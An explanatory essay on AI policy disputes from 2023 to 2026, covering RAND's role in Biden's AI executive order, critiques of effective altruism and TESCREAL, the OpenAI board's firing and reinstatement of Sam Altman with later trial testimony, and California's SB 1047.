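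### RAND and the executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND, a large think tank that has long advised the US government, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House and had founded CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funded.

Senator Ted Cruz later cited the report in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz wrote that Politico had found that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 of the executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. A RAND spokesman described a smaller role, saying RAND had offered initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played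 a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quoted him as saying that RAND exists to do research and share it. Matheny had told colleagues before the signing that RAND's analyses had informed the order.

These accounts differ mainly in emphasis, since outside experts can supply draft text that officials then accept, rewrite or discard. Cruz also noted that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September. This shows that RAND got what it wanted, but not that it wrote the order, and the official had made his case in public.

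Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work that included risks from advanced AI. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI; its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Matheny had been a trustee while RAND was advising on the order, which was a real conflict. But Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Critics close to the Trump administration attacked him again in 2025.

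The order is also weak evidence of a plot to crush small companies. Its main reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any developer was publicly known to have used at the time. Only the richest companies were likely to reach that level soon.

### The House letter, Paul Christiano and the Cruz inquiry

The order gave new work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up a US AI Safety Institute to test models. On 14 December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director. They worried that the institute would fund outside organisations whose research might not be transparent, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety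 Research Funding* reported that they also complained of research findings that cited one another, little rigorous criticism and no agreement on basic definitions. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) connected the letter to RAND, a possible recipient of the planned award.

The letter damaged AI safety researchers' standing with the committee that oversaw NIST, but it did not turn the committee against the institute. In February 2024 three of the six signatories, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, asked for an extra $10 million to establish the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). They wanted both a proper process for awards and more money. The committee was also one of the offices where Politico had found an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow,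 but its leaders still criticised the field.

The next dispute was over Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the standard technique for training chatbots on human feedback and had run a safety team at OpenAI. In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff were in revolt over his expected appointment to the institute because they feared his links to EA and longtermism would compromise its objectivity. The Daily Beast repeated the story in *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* and wrote that he saw a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity.

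That misstated his view. In an April 2023 post, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%, and the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%. These numbers are still alarming, and someone could reasonably ask whether a person who believes them will judge evidence fairly. But an agency set up to test dangerous models would struggle to find experts with no opinion about the danger. The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety at the institute in April 2024, and he gave up his own seat on Anthropic's trust to take the job.

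The Daily Beast article also shows that suspicion of EA had spread so far after FTX that people in AI policy had to deny an association with it. Edouard Harris, co-author of a report on AI risk for the State Department, said he was not an effective altruist. The article suggested that he shared the movement's views anyway, because he had posted for years on the forum LessWrong and had once collaborated with MIRI.

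Cruz opened an inquiry in July 2024, writing to four agencies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* gave his reasoning: agencies had finished all the work required by the executive order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, so outside groups might have supplied the rest of the staff. But in his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz acknowledged that agencies could have given the work to existing staff. He also objected to Christiano, worrying that his past work at OpenAI made him too close to the companies building AI. NIST's staff had reportedly had a different concern, that Christiano was too afraid of AI.

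The accusation persisted into 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described how Matheny had brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET while working in the White House. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. But the documents showed that the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers ultimately paid it. Buchanan said that he had complied with every ethics rule and that President Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. Horizon was still recruiting in 2026 for 2027 placements, and said that nearly all its fellows found a host.

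### The "Stochastic Parrots" authors and the TESCREAL paper

The critics in Politico's reporting also feared that attention to long-term risks would divert Congress from regulating the harms AI was already causing. Scholars on the left had made this argument months earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that language models string together likely words without understanding them, absorb prejudice from their training data and use a great deal of energy.

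The four authors answered the pause letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought its talk of powerful digital minds was fearmongering and hype. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignored actual harms: companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produced.

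Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, extended the criticism in "The TESCREAL bundle", published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most are movements or philosophies whose followers expect technology to transform humanity. Gebru and Torres argued that the overlapping groups behind them had driven the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They wanted researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because these are much easier to test than a system meant to do everything.

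Between them, these critics make three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that focusing on existential risk distracts people from present harms, that the ideas behind this focus descend from eugenics, and that it serves corporate power.

### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Critics on the left argue that attention is limited. A committee that spends its hearings on rogue AI has fewer left for biased hiring software, and newspapers have limited space on their front pages.

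Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Every group was much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

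This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another. But participants could worry about as many risks as they liked, while a Senate committee has to choose what to work on. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas the critics are concerned about the effects of years of funding and lobbying.

There is weaker evidence that attention to existential risk pushed present harms off the agenda. In a December 2023 post on the EA Forum, Erich Grunewald looked at policy, online searches and funding for groups that work on present harms, and found little sign that they had suffered as existential risk gained attention, though he could not observe how they would have done otherwise. Biden's executive order, which RAND supposedly bent towards catastrophic risk, also had sections on workers, consumers, civil rights and privacy. Congress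 passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2023 or 2024, so attention to existential risk can hardly have displaced much legislation there.

### Do these ideas descend from eugenics?

Some history supported Gebru and Torres. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher of existential risk, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In a 2002 paper on existential risks he listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought other developments would make the issue irrelevant. In January 2023 he apologised for a 1990s email that claimed Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Gebru and Torres argued that such attitudes had survived in the newer movements, along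 with the old aim of perfecting humanity.

The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email, saying that EA rests on the belief that all people count equally. EA also has roots in Peter Singer's drowning child argument, and much of its money goes to poor people in Africa. In 2023, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to earlier versions of the TESCREAL argument, which they thought treated a varied set of philosophies, some with left-wing branches, as a conspiracy.

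The bundle also includes people who want opposite things. Torres has grouped EA with effective accelerationism, a movement named in parody of EA that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Torres argues that both sides want a technological utopia and disagree only about how dangerous it is to get there. But that disagreement matters most to anyone deciding whether to regulate AI. The history is fair evidence about some of the movement's thinkers, particularly Bostrom, but it can't settle whether an AI system could escape human control, which depends on how the systems work.

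### Does it serve corporate power?

Warnings of catastrophe can help AI companies by making their products seem powerful and by making the people who build them look like the natural advisers on how to control them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elon Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI, his own AI company.

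The companies' lobbying budgets suggest they had other ways to get what they wanted. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro, more than twice what Horizon received in grants over three years. A pause in training would also have been a poor way to help OpenAI, which was ahead at the time. Both the pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers called for rules that would cost the largest developers money. The letter asked for outside audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI, and the researchers wanted companies to be responsible for their systems.

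## The firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, five weeks after Politico's first report on donor-funded staff in Washington. He returned within five days, and the two directors with the closest links to EA left the board. Many people in the technology industry concluded that effective altruists had tried to seize the leading AI company and nearly destroyed it. Former directors and executives have since testified under oath, and much of the evidence against Altman turns out to have come from colleagues with no known tie to the movement.

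### How a non-profit board could dismiss the chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could raise money from investors but limited their profits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above the cap. By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

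The non-profit's board controlled the whole group, and its duty was to the mission. Most directors were independent and held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's departure. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. The board had nine members at the start of 2023, so a majority was five. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd then left and were not replaced, which reduced the board to six and the majority to four.

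The ties to effective altruism in this table come mainly from Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023). The last four people listed voted to remove Altman.

| Director | Position | Links to EA | After 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | None known | Chief executive again, but off the board until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman | None known | President again, but off the board |
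| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | None known, though he shared some of its worries about AI | Left the board, and left OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his software company, Asana | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET | Had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET | Left the board |
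| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and RAND scientist | Trustee of Effective Ventures | Left the board |

Semafor counted D'Angelo among three directors with "deep ties" to EA. This overstates his connection, which was to Moskovitz as a colleague at Asana, a company that makes software for managing office work. In September, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists. A fairer count is two, Toner and McCauley, who also both sat on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another organisation close to EA.

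People from the movement had sat on the board since 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million and Holden Karnofsky took a seat. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Toner joined the same year.

### 17 to 22 November 2023

Altman joined a video call at about noon on Friday, Pacific time, and learned that the board had fired him. About half an hour later, the board announced publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it no longer had confidence in him. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. At a staff meeting that day, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", and he defended the decision.

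The directors had accused Altman of dishonesty but gave no examples. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision to fire him had nothing to do with malfeasance or with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication.

Investors were already pressing for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The firing put that sale in doubt, which gave many employees a financial reason to want him back, in addition to their loyalty to him.

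On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati and other executives wanted him back. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming company Twitch, after two other candidates had reportedly declined. In a memo to staff, the four directors wrote that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no details. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but Dario Amodei turned it down.

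Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday most of OpenAI's employees, eventually 745 of 770, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. The directors still had legal control of OpenAI, but almost everyone who could build its products was threatening to leave for Microsoft, which already supplied its computing power.

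The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was reinstated by the next day. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

### The "EA coup" reading

Reporters called the firing a coup on the first day, as in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Over the weekend, people argued about who was behind it. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want AI to slow down.) Roberts (2023) quoted him on Monday morning in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for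 effective altruism*. Armstrong had written "if", but people soon told the story without that qualification.

Before Altman was fired, OpenAI's partners were happy to benefit from the board's independence. Microsoft's president argued that month that OpenAI's non-profit status made it more trustworthy than Meta. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was among the first to invest in OpenAI's subsidiary, was asked at a conference about the non-profit's power and replied that "people get hung up on structure", Semafor reported. A week later, he blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in an article for The Information.

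On 22 November the Wall Street Journal traced the turmoil at OpenAI to a split in Silicon Valley over EA, and reported that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over safety concerns similar to those of the movement. By then Semafor had called the episode the movement's second major crisis in a year, after FTX. Roberts said it was hard to know how much EA had contributed, but thought the movement would very likely become even less popular.

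Semafor's main source was Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had lent money to Alameda and funded AI safety groups. He said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. His comments read more naturally as an argument for laws than as the rejection of his own philosophy that the headline described. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and has just watched a company's internal check fail has more reason to want an external one.

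The press had some reason to suspect a safety motive. Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI development and put the chance of disaster between 5% and 50%. The directors had also approached Anthropic, a company with close links to EA. When executives warned Toner that the firing could destroy OpenAI, she reportedly answered that this could be consistent with the mission. Her answer was roughly correct under OpenAI's founding documents, because the directors had promised to serve humanity whether or not the company survived, but it sounded fanatical to investors.

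Effective altruists argued over whether the episode repeated the Bankman-Fried affair. Some thought it did, because inexperienced people with power over billions of dollars would not explain themselves. Others replied that the board made Altman look more respectable, because a public worried about AI could take comfort from a charity overseeing him. In their view, if the directors no longer trusted him, staying quiet would have meant continuing to vouch for him. After FTX, critics had blamed EA's leaders for playing down warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty, whereas at OpenAI critics blamed two people from the same movement for acting on similar warnings about Altman.

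### How effective accelerationism gained

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) had begun online in 2022, partly as a joke and partly as a serious argument. Its best-known founder posted under the name Beff Jezos. Its followers hold that technology and markets have always made people better off, that AI will do so on a larger scale, and that every year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. They see regulation as the main danger.

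The movement had gained a powerful ally in October 2023, before the firing, when the investor Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The manifesto named Beff Jezos among its heroes and listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas holding humanity back. It called preventing life-saving AI from existing a form of murder.

After the board crisis, e/acc followers could say that a handful of safety enthusiasts had taken control of America's most exciting company and almost ruined it within three days. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI's Blowup* described the group as already radical and further radicalised by the weekend. Followers posted on X as though the crisis had been an attack on capitalism. In December, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and was starting an AI hardware company.

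Nobody knows how many people joined e/acc, because it has no members' list and anyone can add the label to a social media profile. It mostly gained vocabulary and respectability, because investors and executives now had a name for their side and an insult for the other. Not everyone in technology accepted that they had to choose between the two sides. On 27 November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum founder, published an essay proposing "d/acc", which would speed up technologies that help people defend themselves and be more careful with the rest.

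### Was Altman fired over safety or honesty?

Shear gave the earliest evidence that the board had not fired Altman over safety. On taking the job, he wrote that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he would not have accepted without its support for selling OpenAI's models. He would have sympathised with a safety motive, so he had no obvious reason to play one down. But his knowledge was second-hand, and Bloomberg reported a day later that he was threatening to leave unless the board could document its reasons for the firing.

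OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and acted within its powers, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board could still have had reasonable grounds to dismiss him. The lawyers also found that it had not acted over product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This suggests that the firing was not a safety dispute, but it does not settle whether Altman was dishonest. Toner and McCauley responded in 2024 that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the review had produced no written report.

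Toner gave details in a podcast interview that May. She said that:

- the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter;
- Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund;
- he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes;
- two executives had described "psychological abuse" by him and supplied screenshots;
- he had lied to other directors while trying to push her off the board over a research paper.

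The paper, which CSET published in October 2023, had compared OpenAI's conduct on safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner's account supports both explanations, because her main complaint was about honesty, but some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety, and a board can't oversee safety processes if it has been misinformed about them.

Toner also said the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them once he suspected anything. She said they told almost nobody except their lawyers, which contradicts an early report, repeated by Semafor, that they had not thought legal advice necessary. Their fear of Altman's resistance explains why they did not warn Microsoft, but not why they stayed silent once he knew. Although they had evidence like Toner's list, they let his allies spend that weekend offering their own explanations.

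On the day Altman returned, Reuters reported one of the rival explanations for his firing. It said researchers had written to the board to warn of a dangerous breakthrough called Q\*, which could solve grade-school mathematics problems. A source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, and Toner did not include the warning among her reasons for firing Altman.

### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

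Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case depended partly on whether Altman was credible, so both sides questioned the people who had removed him.

Sutskever had written a 52-page document for the independent directors at their request. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that most of its screenshots came from Murati and admitted that he had not checked some of her stories with the people involved. He also said that he had waited to act until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. At the trial in May 2026, he confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) also quoted him saying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal",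 including safe AGI. His main complaints were about honesty and management, and his concern about safety followed from them.

Toner testified that Sutskever had approached her first. She attributed the firing to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley described similar problems. She said Altman had lied to another director about whether she wanted Toner removed, as reported in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

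Murati's testimony did the most to connect Altman's honesty with safety. An internal board at OpenAI reviewed new models before release. Murati said Altman had told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared one model to skip that review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. She also complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Yet *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify themselves better. She thought OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Someone could therefore believe much of the board's case and still think that firing Altman was a mistake.

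Zilis told the court that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling directors. This supports Toner's account, but Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever and Murati, who also testified, both run rival AI companies, but Sutskever also had a strong reason not to harm OpenAI because he valued his stake in it at about $7 billion.

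Altman denied the charge, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he said "I was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed "misunderstandings". Musk's lawyer listed four people who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

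On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Jurors reached their verdict in less than two hours, according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his board.

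The testimony largely contradicts the claim that the firing was an EA coup. Sutskever started the process and wrote the case against Altman, largely from Murati's material, and neither had a known link to the movement. The EA-linked directors, Toner and McCauley, still mattered. Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so it would have failed if any one of Toner, McCauley, Sutskever or D'Angelo had not supported it. Toner and McCauley's EA background may have made them readier than most directors to put the mission before the company's value. But there is no good evidence that they set out to slow AI down, and four people who had worked closely with Altman gave a consistent account of why they no longer trusted him.

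### The departures of 2024

Most of this was unknown in early 2024, and Altman looked like the clear winner. Opinion began to turn in May 2024, when Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

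Two other employees had already left in April. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers, and that managers had been angry with him for sending the board a memo about weak security. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

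OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a confidential agreement never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, which put at risk about $1.7 million in shares, most of his family's wealth, according to the New York Times. Vox revealed the arrangement on 17 May.

Altman wrote the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take those shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely. The board had offered no proof when it accused him of lacking candour, but anyone could compare his public statement with these documents. OpenAI released former staff from the agreements and said it had never taken anyone's shares. A year later, twelve former employees filed a brief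 in Musk's case, and one of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about what he knew.

The revelations also cast doubt on the 745 signatures. Toner said in the podcast that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Few would have known about the exit agreements in November, so the agreements can't have caused that fear, but signing the letter was not anonymous.

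More people left later in 2024. John Schulman, another co-founder, went to Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI disbanded his team. Their reasons varied, and some people left for the ordinary reasons people leave a fast-growing company. Still, the departures meant that OpenAI had to explain itself. Reporters had asked in November 2023 why safety advocates had attacked the company, but by the following summer they were asking why it could not keep its safety staff.

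### Lasting harm or vindication?

Gizmodo argued that if AI safety means protecting humanity from a cunning machine, people who could not foresee how their own investors would react had "flunked its first big test". This is unfair to researchers, who do not need boardroom skills to test a model, but it is fairer as a criticism of strategy. For years, some people worried about AI had tried to make it safer by joining the companies and sitting on their boards. The five days in November showed that a board's formal vote had little power against staff, investors and a large partner acting together. Semafor similarly complained that EA's followers were more effective on message boards than in boardrooms.

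Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who has long supported EA, complained in a post at the end of that month that critics of every kind now agreed only that effective altruists had endorsed Bankman-Fried and bungled a coup at OpenAI. He countered with his estimate that the movement had saved about 200,000 lives. He defended EA's record as a whole but did not claim that the board had been right.

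Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued on the day Altman returned that the fight had been about control of the board. In his reading, Altman had tried to remove Toner so that he could choose her successor, and the other directors acted while they still had the votes. Mowshowitz thought they had good reason to act but faulted them for refusing to explain themselves. McCauley's testimony about Altman's attempt to remove Toner later supported a central part of this account.

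The two views are compatible, because the board could be right about Altman and still harm the people associated with it. The "EA coup" story formed over one weekend while the directors said nothing, and the corrections came out over two and a half years in podcasts, depositions and court reports that far fewer people followed. In the technology industry, where the story had spread fastest, EA and AI safety probably never recovered all the goodwill they lost. The general public knew less about the episode. CBS News reported that even in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026, far from everyone in the jury pool had known who Altman was before the trial, and presumably fewer still could have named the directors who fired him.

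Policymakers continued to listen to at least some of those directors. Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves and that governments should regulate them. That September, Toner testified before Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee. The other witnesses included William Saunders, who had resigned from the superalignment team, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots". CSET later made Toner its interim executive director.

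## California's SB 1047

California's legislature was already considering a bill to regulate AI companies when Toner and McCauley called for governments to do so. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and an AI safety group was among its official sponsors. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then, opponents had attacked the people behind the bill almost as much as its contents.

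### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Biden's executive order had used the same operations threshold. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described such models as more advanced than any yet known to exist. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, apart from yearly inflation adjustments.

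The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a crime for a person;
- other harms of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm if the model only provided information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the model did not materially help cause the harm.

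Before training a covered model, a company had to protect it from theft, make sure the company could shut it down, and write a safety plan explaining how the company would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The company had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed, and show the state attorney general the full version on request. Before release, it had to run the tests and keep records that would let outsiders repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

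Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check each year whether the company was complying, and a senior executive would sign a statement to the attorney general. The company would also have 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model.

Under the bill, employees could take concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and companies could not stop or punish them. This protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, and it applied even if the employer had broken no law, as long as the employee had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI's exit agreements had become public three months before the bill passed, so legislators had a recent example of a company discouraging such disclosures.

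The attorney general could sue a company for breaking these rules. For a first violation, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. Fines applied only if the violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could award damages or order a company to stop. The bill also required large data centres to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and set out plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

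### Which developers the bill would have reached

Suppose computing power costs $75 million per 10²⁶ operations. Four imaginary developers would have stood as follows:

| Developer | Operations | Cost | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company training a new model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $150 million | Yes |
| A well-funded start-up training a new model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $90 million | No, because it spent less than $100 million |
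| A start-up fine-tuning an open model that was itself covered | 2 × 10²⁴ | $1.5 million | No |
| A large company fine-tuning the same open model | 4 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | Yes |

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, training it further for a particular purpose, would have taken on a developer's duties only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The large company in the first row would have risked a fine of up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for a later one.

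Falling computing prices would have helped smaller developers. If prices halved, a company could use twice as many operations before its computing costs passed $100 million.

The start-up in the third row would have had no duties under the bill, but the company that released the original model would have had several. Its safety plan would have had to consider what others might do by modifying the model, including removing its safeguards. The definition of a modified copy was badly drafted and, read literally, left out cheap fine-tuning, but the company would still have had to test for the risks of modification. These duties were why the bill worried supporters of open models so much, even though it exempted nearly everyone who used them.

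### What Wiener changed in August 2024

Wiener had already narrowed the bill in June by adding a $100 million cost threshold. The definition that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed that spring had none, so it could have covered more companies as training became cheaper.

He made larger changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at one of the sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed the changes, which included these:

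| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying compliance | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, with no new criminal penalty |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Fines | Possible without harm or an imminent threat | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
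| Fine-tuning | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered only if it also cost more than $10 million |
| Prices | Developers and data centres had to publish uniform prices | No such requirement |

"Reasonable assurance" sounded like a promise that nothing would go wrong. "Reasonable care" is the usual test in negligence cases, and it depends on how a company behaved, so a careful company may cause harm without being negligent.

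The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while making it more likely to pass. But the bill also became stricter in a few respects. Companies now had to publish their safety plans, auditors faced binding rules and fines, and the final text required the first audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The bill had three official sponsors. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Another was Encode Justice (now Encode), a youth organisation. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group with no particular interest in existential risk. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, this group contributed the idea for CalCompute. Alexander relied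 mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill, so his account is better evidence of what they believed than of why Newsom acted.

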